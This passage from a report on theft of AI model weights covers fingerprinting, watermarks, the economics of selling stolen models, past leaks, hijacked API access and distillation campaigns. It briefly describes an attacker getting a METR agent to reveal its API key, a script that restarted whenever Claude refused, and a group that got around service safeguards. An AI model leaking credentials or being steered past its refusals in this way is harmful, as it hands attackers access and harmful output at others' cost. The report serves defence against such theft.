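Some methods search for unusual prompts that draw a particular reply only from the original model and models derived from it. These prompts work like trigger phrases, except that the developer finds them after training. Other methods compare answers to ordinary questions. Godinot and colleagues warn that neither kind of fingerprint has a theoretical guarantee on false alarms, so error rates must be measured by experiment.

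*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes TOPF, a method that deals with the randomness of generated text by using the probabilities that models assign to it. TOPF uses about 20 answers from the suspected service. The developer runs its own model and three published reference models over each answer and records the probability that each model gives to every token. A small neural network, trained in advance, turns these probabilities into a score. The suspect counts as related if it is clearly closer to the developer's model than to the reference models.

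The table gives the share of related models that each kind of test found when it wrongly flagged 3% of unrelated ones. The related models included quantised copies, copies with further training and merges with other models.

| Original model | TOPF | Best older test using answers | Best test using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93% | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 41% | 92% |
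| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% | 53% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 74% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 51% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 87% | 69% | 89% |

For most of these models, TOPF did about as well as a test with access to the weights. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where an older method that searches for special prompts did better. Quantised copies stayed very close to the original, while further training moved a model away from it and merging blurred the pattern most. For Qwen3-8B, TOPF found 89% of the related models with 20 questions but only 69% with three.

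A 3% false-alarm rate is too high for searching thousands of services. Among the 5,000 in the earlier example, the developer would get about 150 false alarms and at most one true match. TOPF is much more useful when the developer already suspects a particular service. Yang and colleagues say it should be supporting evidence rather than definitive proof.

### Comparing the suspect with unrelated models

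The tests so far need the developer's weights or its secrets. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe one that a journalist or a rival company could run, provided that both models are open to questions. It uses thousands of short, random prompts and looks only at the next token that each model produces:

**agreement = prompts with the same next token ÷ all prompts**

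Unrelated models agree quite often, so no fixed level of agreement proves that two models are related. The tester therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models that it can't have come from. The suspect counts as a descendant only if it agrees with the supposed original significantly more often than with any of the controls.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 open models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, they found 80–90% of the real relations between models, and 90–95% of the relations they reported were real. When they named the supposed original in advance, as a developer would, nearly all the relations they reported were real.

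Using more prompts helped the test find more descendants, but it also made the test sensitive enough to pick up similarities that had other causes, such as shared training data.

The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, the share of correct findings fell to 55% in one collection of models and below 10% in another, which contained many specialised models. Someone testing a suspected copy of a leading closed model would need controls of similar ability, because otherwise the suspect and the original could agree more often just by being better than the controls. There may be only a few such models to use.

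### Marks inside the file

Stronger tests become possible once the developer or a court has the file itself, whether through a seizure, a court order or somebody publishing the weights, as in the Mistral leak described in "What thieves have done in practice". If the operator hasn't changed the weights, the developer can compare them with its own, since a trillion identical weights can't be a coincidence.

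An altered copy takes more work to identify. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* first compares the two models' architectures and tokenisers, then their weights if the result is inconclusive. A matching architecture alone is weak evidence of copying, because Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all use many of the same standard components.

A mark in the weights can also record where a copy came from. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a mark that encodes a 128-bit message with the time and the location of the server. They spread the message over randomly chosen weights in one layer, changing each slightly, and added an error-correcting code so that they could still read it if some bits were damaged. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, less than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and they recovered the message without error. However,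 they tested only a short training run and a single marked layer, and they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, so a developer could put a different message in the copy on every server. If the file turned up later, the message would show which server it had come from and roughly when. This information, which a test on answers can't normally provide, would help the developer find the thief and close the security gap.

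### Related, distilled or stolen

A match shows that two models are related, but not how they came to be related. For instance, a service might forward its customers' questions to the developer's API and resell the answers. Every trigger phrase and fingerprint would then match, because the answers come from the original model. The developer can check for this by searching its own logs for the test questions.

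Two models can also be lawfully built from the same earlier model. Public documentation cited in Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) shows that some of Nvidia's Nemotron models contain weights from Alibaba's Qwen, an open-weight family. A developer that builds its model on published weights has to make sure that the model's fingerprint comes from the developer's own training, not from the published weights.

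Distillation is the hardest alternative to rule out. Telling it apart from further training of the original weights is an open problem, according to course slides from the University of Southern California's INK Lab. The slides also note that models trained on similar data can look alike without any copying. Marks in a model's text can carry over to a model trained on that text. *How To Catch a Distilled Model* uses this effect by hiding signatures in a model's answers so that its developer can detect distillation. A French mark like the one above could therefore turn up in a distilled model as well as in a stolen one.

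A planted reply to a secret trigger question is better evidence of copying. A competitor who doesn't know the question is very unlikely to have asked it while collecting training data, so a model distilled from the collected answers would have no example of the reply. A match with an unreleased model also points strongly to copying, because outsiders could not have questioned it.

Even a proven copy can be authorised, since a cloud company may host a closed model under contract with its developer. To prove theft, the developer has to show how the weights left its control, using access logs, contracts or a mark that identifies the server.

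The operator might also claim to have trained the model itself, and could plant its own trigger phrases to support the claim. Russinovich and colleagues would settle such disputes by asking who can show that the earliest public version responds to their trigger phrases. A closed model has no public version of its weights, so its developer would need other dated records. Gloaguen and colleagues mention records of the training data, computing logs and electricity bills.

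None of this identifies the operator, because the company named on the website may be a reseller that has never seen the weights and doesn't know where its supplier got them. The developer has to trace the operator through payments, company registrations, hosting contracts and anything the chip supplier has noticed.

### What the developer can do with a match

A developer with a match and some evidence of copying can ask the operator's cloud provider and payment company to cut off the service. These companies may act under their own terms of business before a court rules, so this is probably the quickest remedy. A service that has to move to new chips and find a new way to take payments loses customers even if nobody is convicted.

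The developer can also sue, most obviously for theft of trade secrets. A match on answers may not win the case, but it could help persuade a court to order an inspection of the operator's file, which would allow the stronger tests on the weights. A lawsuit may force the developer to reveal its trigger questions, so it would be sensible to plant several sets and disclose only one. Business customers of the service also face legal risks, covered in "Finding buyers before the model loses its value".

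Takedown requests and lawsuits achieve little against a state, or against an operator in a country whose authorities protect it. The main consequence in these cases is diplomatic. Banerjee thinks a state that published a stolen American model or offered it through an API would be easy to catch, and that states are unlikely to publish one because of the diplomatic damage.

The main gap in this kind of detection is private use, because a company or intelligence agency that uses a stolen model in-house has no reason to let outsiders send it questions. A seller with a few trusted customers can also keep the developer out. The developer could look for a statistical mark in text that the operator publishes, but it would need a lot of lightly edited text of the right kind. Otherwise, the developer would probably learn of the copy only from an informant, traces of the theft in its own systems, or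 another leak of the file.

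## Finding buyers before the model loses its value

An operator with chips and a working copy of the model still needs buyers. It can sell access to the running model or sell the weights themselves. Either way, it has to sell quickly, because developers keep releasing better models and free ones keep catching up.

### Competing with the developer on price

Banerjee thinks thieves won't profit from offering a stolen model to the public through an API. A state such as Russia has too few chips and no economies of scale, so it couldn't match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee allows one exception, a model that the developer hasn't yet released and that gives better value than anything on the market. Even then, Banerjee expects the developer to release its own best model and win on cost.

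The point about chips matters less for a small service, which needs only a few dozen of them.

The point about scale is stronger, but one objection is that a thief has no training or research costs to recover. The developer does, so it has to charge more than it costs to run the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* explains that a developer spreads the cost of training over all its users, but incurs the cost of running the model with every use. The thief's savings per token therefore shrink as the developer sells more tokens.

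Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on research and training, then sells 2,000 trillion output tokens in a year. To recover the $5 billion from those sales, it has to charge $2.50 per million tokens on top of the cost of running the model. If that cost is $0.54 per million, the developer breaks even at $3.04. The hypothetical 32-chip service in "What it costs to run the copy at scale" cost $2.16 per million with as many customers as it could handle, so its operator could charge up to $0.88 less than the developer's break-even price without losing money.

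The developer could cut its price until the thief loses money on each token, but it probably wouldn't. It has already spent the $5 billion, so it would still gain from every sale above $0.54. But a cut from $3.04 to $2.16 would cost it $1.76 billion a year, and the thief's service can handle only about 0.1% as many tokens as the developer sells. A lawyer's letter to the thief's cloud provider is far cheaper.

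Banerjee's argument is therefore too strong for a thief who runs a small service, but staying small also limits income. At $0.88 per million tokens, the 32-chip service would make less than $2 million a year. Even that would require about 290,000 daily customers making 20 requests each, and the thief would have to attract them without the developer noticing.

The thief also competes with companies such as Umans, which sell access to open-weight models they didn't pay to train. These companies can advertise, sign contracts and take ordinary payments. The thief has no cost advantage over them, so the stolen model has to be better than the open-weight ones.

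### Selling what the developer refuses to sell

A thief can offer a different product from the developer's. Some customers want answers that the developer's model refuses to give, or don't want the developer to monitor them. Others live in countries the developer doesn't serve. These customers might pay much more than the developer charges, in which case economies of scale would hardly matter.

For 18 days in June 2026, no customer could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export them to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable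 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes the 30 June letter that ended the requirement.

Anyone already running a stolen copy of Fable 5 would have had no competition from its developer during those 18 days. Banerjee assumes that a developer can always compete with a thief by offering a better product, but in this case the government had forbidden the developer to do so. Still, 18 days is very little time to find customers, and a thief can't plan a business around unpredictable bans.

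Free open-weight models also limit what a thief can charge for a stolen model that doesn't refuse requests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models too. In a test that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists for October 2026, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. A criminal has reason to pay for a stolen model only if it can do something that GLM-5.3 can't. Even then, the criminal could instead buy stolen access to the developers' own services on the black market, which "What thieves have done in practice" describes.

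Customers with something to hide would also have to trust the operator, who can read their requests and could sell those requests or offer them to the police in return for leniency. Most customers also cannot easily tell whether they are getting the stolen model or a free one that has been renamed. If many such services are fakes, customers will pay little for any of them, including a real one.

### Selling the file

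A thief with no chips or customers can sell the weights for a single payment. Many companies and most governments could supply the chips and engineers to run them, but few would want to buy stolen goods. Banerjee assumes that the only buyers would be countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. A large company that US courts can't easily reach might also be interested.

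Buyers want to know that the file is genuine before they pay. If the seller proves it by handing over the file, the buyer has no reason to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. It also affects lawful sales of secrets, but lawful sellers can rely on contracts and courts.

The seller can instead run the model and let the buyer question it. If the developer already sells access to the same model, the buyer can compare the seller's answers with those from the developer's API. But the seller may be forwarding the questions to that API. Running the model on a machine with no outside connection would rule this out, but the two sides would have to agree on who controls the machine, since whoever does could keep the file or swap it for another. They could use an intermediary, but both sides would have to trust that person to handle stolen goods. Either side might also be working for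 the police.

The seller can't credibly promise exclusivity either, because nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file. This lowers the price of the first sale as well as later ones. Suppose a buyer would pay $100 million to be the only outsider with the model, but $30 million if its rivals had the model too. Once the seller has the $100 million, it can earn another $30 million from a second buyer. The first buyer can anticipate this and will offer closer to $30 million.

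A broker that hopes to do more business has a reputation to protect, so buyers can trust its promises a bit more than those of a thief with one file to sell. But even an honest broker can't offer real exclusivity, because the developer still has the model and usually sells access to it.

### What a state might pay

Banerjee guesses that a state might pay $100 million or more, then gives three reasons to doubt it. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, the stolen model adds little to what the state can get for free. The state also couldn't make money by selling access, and it would learn little from the weights about how to build the next model.

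Sources disagree somewhat about how much a buyer could learn from the weights. Banerjee mentions that if the developer trained the model on its internal documents, a thief could extract research secrets by asking the model for them. A reader of Banerjee's essay doubted that this would yield much, but thought the weights might reveal something about the architecture and even the training data. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, agree that weights can reveal some of the methods behind a model. Such methods are very valuable, since improvements in them halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. However, most of this knowledge is in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads, so a state that wanted it would do better to recruit an employee than to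 buy stolen weights.

In RAND's attack budgets, Nevo put a routine operation by a capable state at about $10 million. If that is enough to steal the file, such a state has little reason to buy it for ten times as much. The most likely buyers are governments that can run a leading model but can't steal one, and perhaps some that could steal one but prefer not to use their own hackers.

A recent case suggests how such a sale might work. Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for a US defence contractor, stole eight "zero-day exploits", techniques for attacking software through flaws that nobody has fixed yet. He sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that openly advertises itself as a reseller to customers including the Russian government, according to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). MeriTalk's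 *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that the tools were meant only for the US government. MyChesCo's *Treasury Rolls Out New Sanctions, Cyber Designations, and Bank Crackdown* gives the price as millions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

So some brokers with state customers buy stolen software. Williams's price was far below $100 million, but exploits differ from model weights. They are small and ready to use, and they can stop working the day the software maker fixes the flaw. Stolen weights take much more effort to use and never stop working, though they may have free substitutes within months.

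### Legal risks for buyers and hosts

Under US law, knowingly buying or possessing a stolen trade secret is punishable by up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the aim is to benefit a foreign government. The developer can also sue anyone who acquired the secret and knew, or had reason to know, that it was stolen.

A cloud company that unknowingly hosts a stolen model is probably safe until the developer tells it. After that, it has reason to know the model is stolen and would be taking a serious risk by continuing to host it. It's less clear whether a business that only buys answers from the model has used the developer's secret. But that business could lose the service overnight, and it would find it hard to plead ignorance if an unknown company had offered it a leading closed model at a suspiciously low price.

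The US can also punish foreign buyers without taking them to court. On 24 February 2026, the State Department sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. This was the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The Treasury imposed parallel sanctions under an existing executive order, as Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* explains. In *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft*, the law firm Steptoe describes a growing risk for foreign companies that benefit from stolen secrets, including ones that are difficult to sue.

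Sanctions cut a company off from US suppliers and, in practice, from most international banks. That would seriously harm an AI company that rents American chips, and the harm could easily outweigh the benefit of a model with a few months' lead. A company already under sanctions has much less to lose.

Export rules currently add little difficulty, because BIS removed its export-control category for model weights in November 2026. The category had gone unenforced but was still legally in effect until then, as Pillsbury had warned exporters. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so it might have missed some important models. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below that threshold.

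The Commerce Department can still restrict an individual model by letter, as it did with Fable 5. That letter raised the question of whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on a US server wasn't an export, provided they couldn't download it. A thief who sends the file abroad can't rely on that exemption. If a model is restricted this way, selling its weights to a foreign buyer would therefore probably break export law as well as trade-secret law.

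### How soon a free model catches up

Sellers can charge a premium for a stolen model only until an open-weight model is equally good. Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by measuring how much earlier a closed model reached the same benchmark score. The estimates depend heavily on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

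| What the tests measure | Lag of open-weight models | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking and computer security, August 2026 | 4–7 months | UK AI Security Institute, reported by Semafor |
| Hacking and computer security, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Various skills, public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
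| Various skills, secret questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The longer lag on secret questions is probably closer to what customers would notice, because public questions can leak into training data and developers can tune their models to do well on them. For a thief who hopes to sell to criminals, the lag in hacking skills matters more than the average lag.

The thief doesn't get the whole lag:

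**months of advantage = lag − age of the model when stolen − months of set-up**

A thief who takes a model one month after its release and needs two months to set up a service has one month to earn the money back if the lag is four months, and six months if it is nine.

A thief's chance of finding buyers also depends on which model was stolen. In June 2026, the open-source model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. yaroslavvb (2026) notes in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that this matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but that Fable 5 scored 60. Stolen GPT-5.4 weights would therefore have offered buyers nothing special, while Fable 5 was still well ahead of GLM-5.2.

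Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a month later. Only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol ranked above it on the same index, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). On the 35 tests Moonshot published, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30. Moonshot chose those tests, so the results may overstate K3's abilities, but by then the weights of any closed model except the very best were worth little to a seller.

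The lag could grow if governments restrict open-weight models. In July 2026, Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, and that Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, thieves would lose their main free competitors.

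### How fast the price falls

Even before a free model catches up, competition lowers what customers will pay for a given level of ability. If the value of a stolen model falls by the same factor every year, then:

**share of value left after t months = (yearly factor)^(−t/12)**

Suppose the factor is six. About 64% of the value is then left after three months, 41% after six and 17% after twelve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) is the source of the sixfold figure. It estimates how fast the computation needed to reach a given ability falls as algorithms improve. That is only a proxy for price, which also depends on chip rents, competition and sellers' profit margins.

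Direct measurements of how fast prices fall differ widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds a slower decline, with prices halving every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. The results may differ largely because Du compares models within the same price class, and a class can improve a great deal while its price hardly moves.

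| Basis | Yearly fall | Left after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency (Ho and colleagues) | 6-fold | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| Price at equal performance (Epoch AI) | At least 3.3-fold | At most 74% | At most 55% | At most 30% |
| Price of cheap models (Du) | 1.9-fold | 85% | 73% | 53% |
| Price of mid-priced models (Du) | 1.6-fold | 89% | 80% | 64% |

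The service can become unprofitable long before the model loses its value. If the 32-chip service starts by charging $4 per million tokens and its costs stay at $2.16, a sixfold yearly fall in price makes it unprofitable after about four months. At Du's rate for cheap models, this takes almost a year. Better serving software or lower rents would give the operator more time, but much of the fall in price comes from new models that do the same work with less computation, which doesn't reduce the cost of running an old model.

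A stolen model's price also does not always fall smoothly. A model that can do something no other model can may keep its full price for months, then lose most of it in the week a free equivalent appears. Nevo pointed out that the market hardly matters to a buyer who wants the model for one particular job.

### No updates

A stolen model doesn't get the updates that the developer's customers receive, so it falls behind as new versions come out. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, then GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 by late April 2026. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.2, a difference about as large as the average gap between open and closed models. Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download from 20 April, scores 151.6. The margins of error are too wide to say that K2.6 is better than GPT-5, but someone who had stolen GPT-5 on the day of its release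 would by then have had no clear advantage over a free model.

The operator can use web search to give the model recent information and a little further training to adapt it to particular tasks, but neither turns GPT-5 into GPT-5.5. The operator would have to steal the newer model too, and Banerjee suspects that an attacker might get only one chance, because developers would tighten their security after the first theft.

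### Models that nobody else can buy

Banerjee sees decent value in stealing a model before its release. The developer doesn't sell it yet, so customers can't get it elsewhere, and the thief has extra time before free, open-weight models catch up. If the developer keeps a model in-house for three months and open-weight models match it four months after its release, a thief who takes it at the start has seven months instead of four, less set-up time.

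An unreleased model is the hardest kind to sell. A buyer of the file has no public version to compare it with and can judge it only by what it does. Anyone offering access to an unknown model of exceptional ability would immediately attract every developer's attention, and the model's own developer would recognise it. That developer could then release the model early, unless it had held the model back because of safety concerns or unfinished work. Banerjee adds that company bureaucracy might slow the release.

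Banerjee therefore expects most of the value to come from private use, particularly if the model can speed up AI research. In Banerjee's example, a lagging country steals a model that makes AI research five times as fast and uses it to overtake its rivals. Such a thief needs no buyers and would lose part of its advantage by selling the model. "Who can profit in spite of the running costs" covers who could use a stolen model this way.

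## What thieves have done in practice

Model weights have leaked from AI companies several times, but the people who took them usually gave them away. People who wanted to make money from another company's model have mostly stolen access to it or collected its answers.

### Three leaked models

In October 2022, someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures by subscription. Within days, its new image generator was circulating online as a free download. The model was adapted from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator with about a billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter it took up about 2 GB, so it ran on an ordinary gaming card. The free software that hobbyists already used for Stable Diffusion could soon run it.

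The files were openly labelled and NovelAI confirmed the break-in, so nobody needed a fingerprint to recognise the model. Users were more worried that their copy might not work as well as the paid service. To check, they generated a picture of the cartoon character Asuka from a fixed list of settings and compared it with the one NovelAI's service produced. If the pictures differed, something in their set-up was wrong.

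Hobbyists then blended the leaked weights with other models and published the results. Some paid image websites probably earned money from these blends, but no one is known to have published how much, and the person who took the files isn't known to have earned anything. NovelAI stayed in business and later sold much better image models.

In February 2023, Meta announced its first LLaMA models, four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, on condition that they didn't use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted all four models, roughly 235 GB in total, on the message board 4chan. Their origin was clear, and Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then the models had spread widely.

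Hobbyists and researchers were the main users of the leaked files. The programmer Georgi Gerganov soon published llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smallest model on a laptop. At 4 bits per weight, that model needs only about 3.5 GB. Nobody is known to have built a significant business on the leaked files, and the opportunity ended in July 2023, when Meta published Llama 2, a better model that most companies could use commercially for free.

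The third leak involved the French developer Mistral. In late January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a 70-billion-parameter language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Users noticed that it expected prompts in Mistral's format and that its answers resembled those of the company's paid model. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an old model. He said the copy was quantised and watermarked, and that Mistral had built the model on Llama 2.

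The 4-bit version of Miqu was about 40 GB, which fits on two high-end gaming graphics cards. Hobbyists ran it at home and blended it with other models, as they had with NovelAI's model. No one is known to have made money from it. A company would have had good reason to avoid using it, since it came without a licence and its owner was known within days.

These leaks are weak evidence of whether chips and running costs would stop a thief, because the leaked models were small enough to run at home. Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits, by contrast, is more than ten times the size of Miqu. The leaks do show that weights are worth little to a seller once they are public. Anyone could download them for free, so an operator could charge only for running them on customers' behalf.

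### Making someone else pay for the chips

A customer's software identifies itself to a developer's API with a secret code called a key. Someone who steals a key can use the model without having the weights, chips or serving software, and the customer gets the bill.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, lost such a key in March 2026. One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A bug in an app there silently switched off the login, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, got an agent to reveal its key, and used the key for three weeks. The tokens would have cost about $600,000, according to METR (2026), but the model's developer had given METR free credits.

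That is an average of about $28,600 a day, more than twice the running cost of the hypothetical 32-chip service in "What it costs to run the copy at scale". At $10.85 per chip-hour, it is enough to rent about 110 B300 chips around the clock. This comparison slightly overstates how much computation the attacker got, because API prices include the developer's profit margin. Still, the attacker got a great deal of computation from this one key and spent almost nothing.

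METR gives several reasons for not noticing sooner. Its ordinary tests use enormous numbers of tokens, and its staff were used to seeing strange error messages about usage limits. Its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had hit those limits. The credits were free, so there was no bill to alarm anyone and no way to cap spending on the key.

Two months later, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to leading models. METR found no sign that they had accessed any non-public data. Some of its keys would be much more valuable to a thief than the one stolen in March, because METR sometimes tests models before their release or with their safeguards switched off. A thief with a key to an unreleased model could use it without stealing its weights.

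### What hijacked accounts cost their owners

The security company Sysdig calls this kind of theft "LLMjacking". In May 2024, Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, described attackers who had stolen a customer's cloud credentials and were checking which AI services they could reach. Their software could test credentials for ten different services. Brucato calculated the most that such an attack could cost the victim if it used Anthropic's Claude 2 up to Amazon's usage limits:

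**500,000 tokens per minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day**

This is a worst-case estimate, which assumes that the attacker hits the limit every minute of the day in all four regions and that half of the tokens are output. Sysdig later put the maximum at more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model. The $28,600 a day at METR is better evidence of what thieves actually use, although it is only one case and METR had unusually generous limits.

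Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that thieves made more than 85,000 requests through stolen accounts over several months. On most days they made only hundreds, but they made 61,000 within three hours on 11 July 2024. About 95% of the prompts Sysdig analysed were for role-playing, in which the model acts as a character. One user was a student at a Russian university working on a degree project.

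Sysdig could read the prompts only when attackers hadn't checked whether the account was recording them, so more careful criminals may have used the models for something worse. But the sample shows demand from people who can't or won't buy access normally, such as people banned by a developer or living in countries under sanctions. A seller of stolen weights might hope to attract the same customers.

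Thieves' traffic often looks different from the account owner's. In *LLMjacking*, Morin (2026) advises companies to treat a sudden rise in AI spending as a possible security problem, not just an accounting one. Other clues in Sysdig's cases were requests from many unfamiliar internet addresses, attempts to switch on models the customer had never used, and test requests whose only apparent purpose was to find out what the credentials could do. None of these clues would help a developer find stolen weights, because the operator's customers never appear in the developer's logs.

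### What stolen access sells for

Sellers of stolen access usually route their customers' requests through a proxy. The proxy sends each request to the model with one of the stolen keys and returns the answer, so customers never see the keys and the seller can replace any that stop working.

Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes one such proxy, which sold 30 days of access for $30. A public page showed how many tokens the proxy's customers had used. In about four and a half days, the proxy handled 132,651 requests and 2.2 billion tokens, worth $21,868 by its own count. That figure is too low because every token was priced as input, which is cheaper than output. Sysdig assumed that half of the tokens were output and estimated their value at almost $50,000.

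The true figure is probably closer to the lower one, because the average request used about 16,700 tokens, and most of those must have been the earlier conversation rather than the new answer. With eight input tokens for every output token, the total is about $28,000, or $6,100 a day.

Each customer paid the seller about $1 a day. To pay for the tokens, the seller would have needed more than 6,000 customers, each making fewer than five requests a day. Such light use seems very unlikely for people who spend hours in role-play, and only 18 people were using the proxy when Sysdig recorded the figures. The business almost certainly worked only because the owners of the stolen keys paid for the tokens.

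The same seller would have struggled to run a stolen model. Renting a server with eight B300 chips currently costs almost $2,100 a day, so about 2,100 customers would have to pay $1 a day just to cover the rent. At this end of the market, stolen weights also have to compete with stolen access, which costs its seller next to nothing.

A more professional operation sold access at 40–60% below the normal price. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) traces it to a marketplace that offered models from more than 30 providers and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. Automated scanners searched the internet for unprotected AI servers, a second system tested what they found, and the marketplace resold the access. Some targets were companies' own machines running free software such as vLLM, so the criminals were also stealing computing time on those companies' chips.

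GPT-5.5 output normally costs $30 per million tokens, so it would sell for $12 to $18 at a 40–60% discount. If OpenAI's gross margin is 50%, as Epoch AI guesses, a million tokens cost OpenAI about $15 to produce. An operator running stolen GPT-5.5 weights less efficiently than OpenAI would therefore lose money at most prices between $12 and $18.

Cohen and Fogel recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. The sessions were attempts rather than sales, and by late January 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign with other aims. Pillar Security, which employs Cohen and Fogel, and Sysdig both sell protection against such attacks, so they have an interest in making the problem look serious.

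Court records give some independent support. Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, naming people who allegedly used stolen customer credentials to run proxies to its own AI service and Google's. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* reports that the group got around the services' safeguards, resold the access and gave buyers instructions for making sexual images, often of celebrities. Some customers evidently wanted a model that wouldn't refuse, and the resold access gave them one without stolen weights.

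Some discounted access comes from sources other than stolen keys. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers, mostly in China, who pool access from many sources. The resellers use up free trials, pass requests through companies' unprotected customer-support bots and sometimes pay with stolen credit cards. The developer or another business bears the cost, and the resellers' customers get a current model at a large discount.

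Stolen access has disadvantages too. The owner can cancel a key at any moment, whereas a thief can keep copied weights for good. The developer can also usually record requests and block some of them. One script that Sysdig found was written to restart whenever Claude refused to answer. Someone with the weights could avoid this problem by training the model not to refuse.

### Collecting answers to train another model

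The biggest campaigns on record are for distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and MiniMax for 13 million. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers.

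A much larger campaign followed between 22 April and 5 June 2026, when almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, according to a letter from Anthropic to two US senators. Freifeld (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

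Over those 45 days, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which is not unusual for a frequent user. Anthropic could recognise such campaigns only by comparing accounts. In the February cases, it found that hundreds of accounts had together sent nearly identical prompts tens of thousands of times. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. The metadata of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

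One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. A competitor can therefore hide its distillation in the same market that gives banned hobbyists cheap access.

The answers probably cost much less than training a model from scratch. If the 28.8 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would cost about $860,000 at GPT-5.5's price of $30 per million tokens. This estimate is rough, because answers to programming agents can be much longer and buyers can pay less by sharing subscriptions. The buyer also has to train and run its own model. But even several million dollars would be far less than the hundreds of millions that the most expensive training runs cost.

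Distillers can also keep up with new versions. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### The advisory of September 2026

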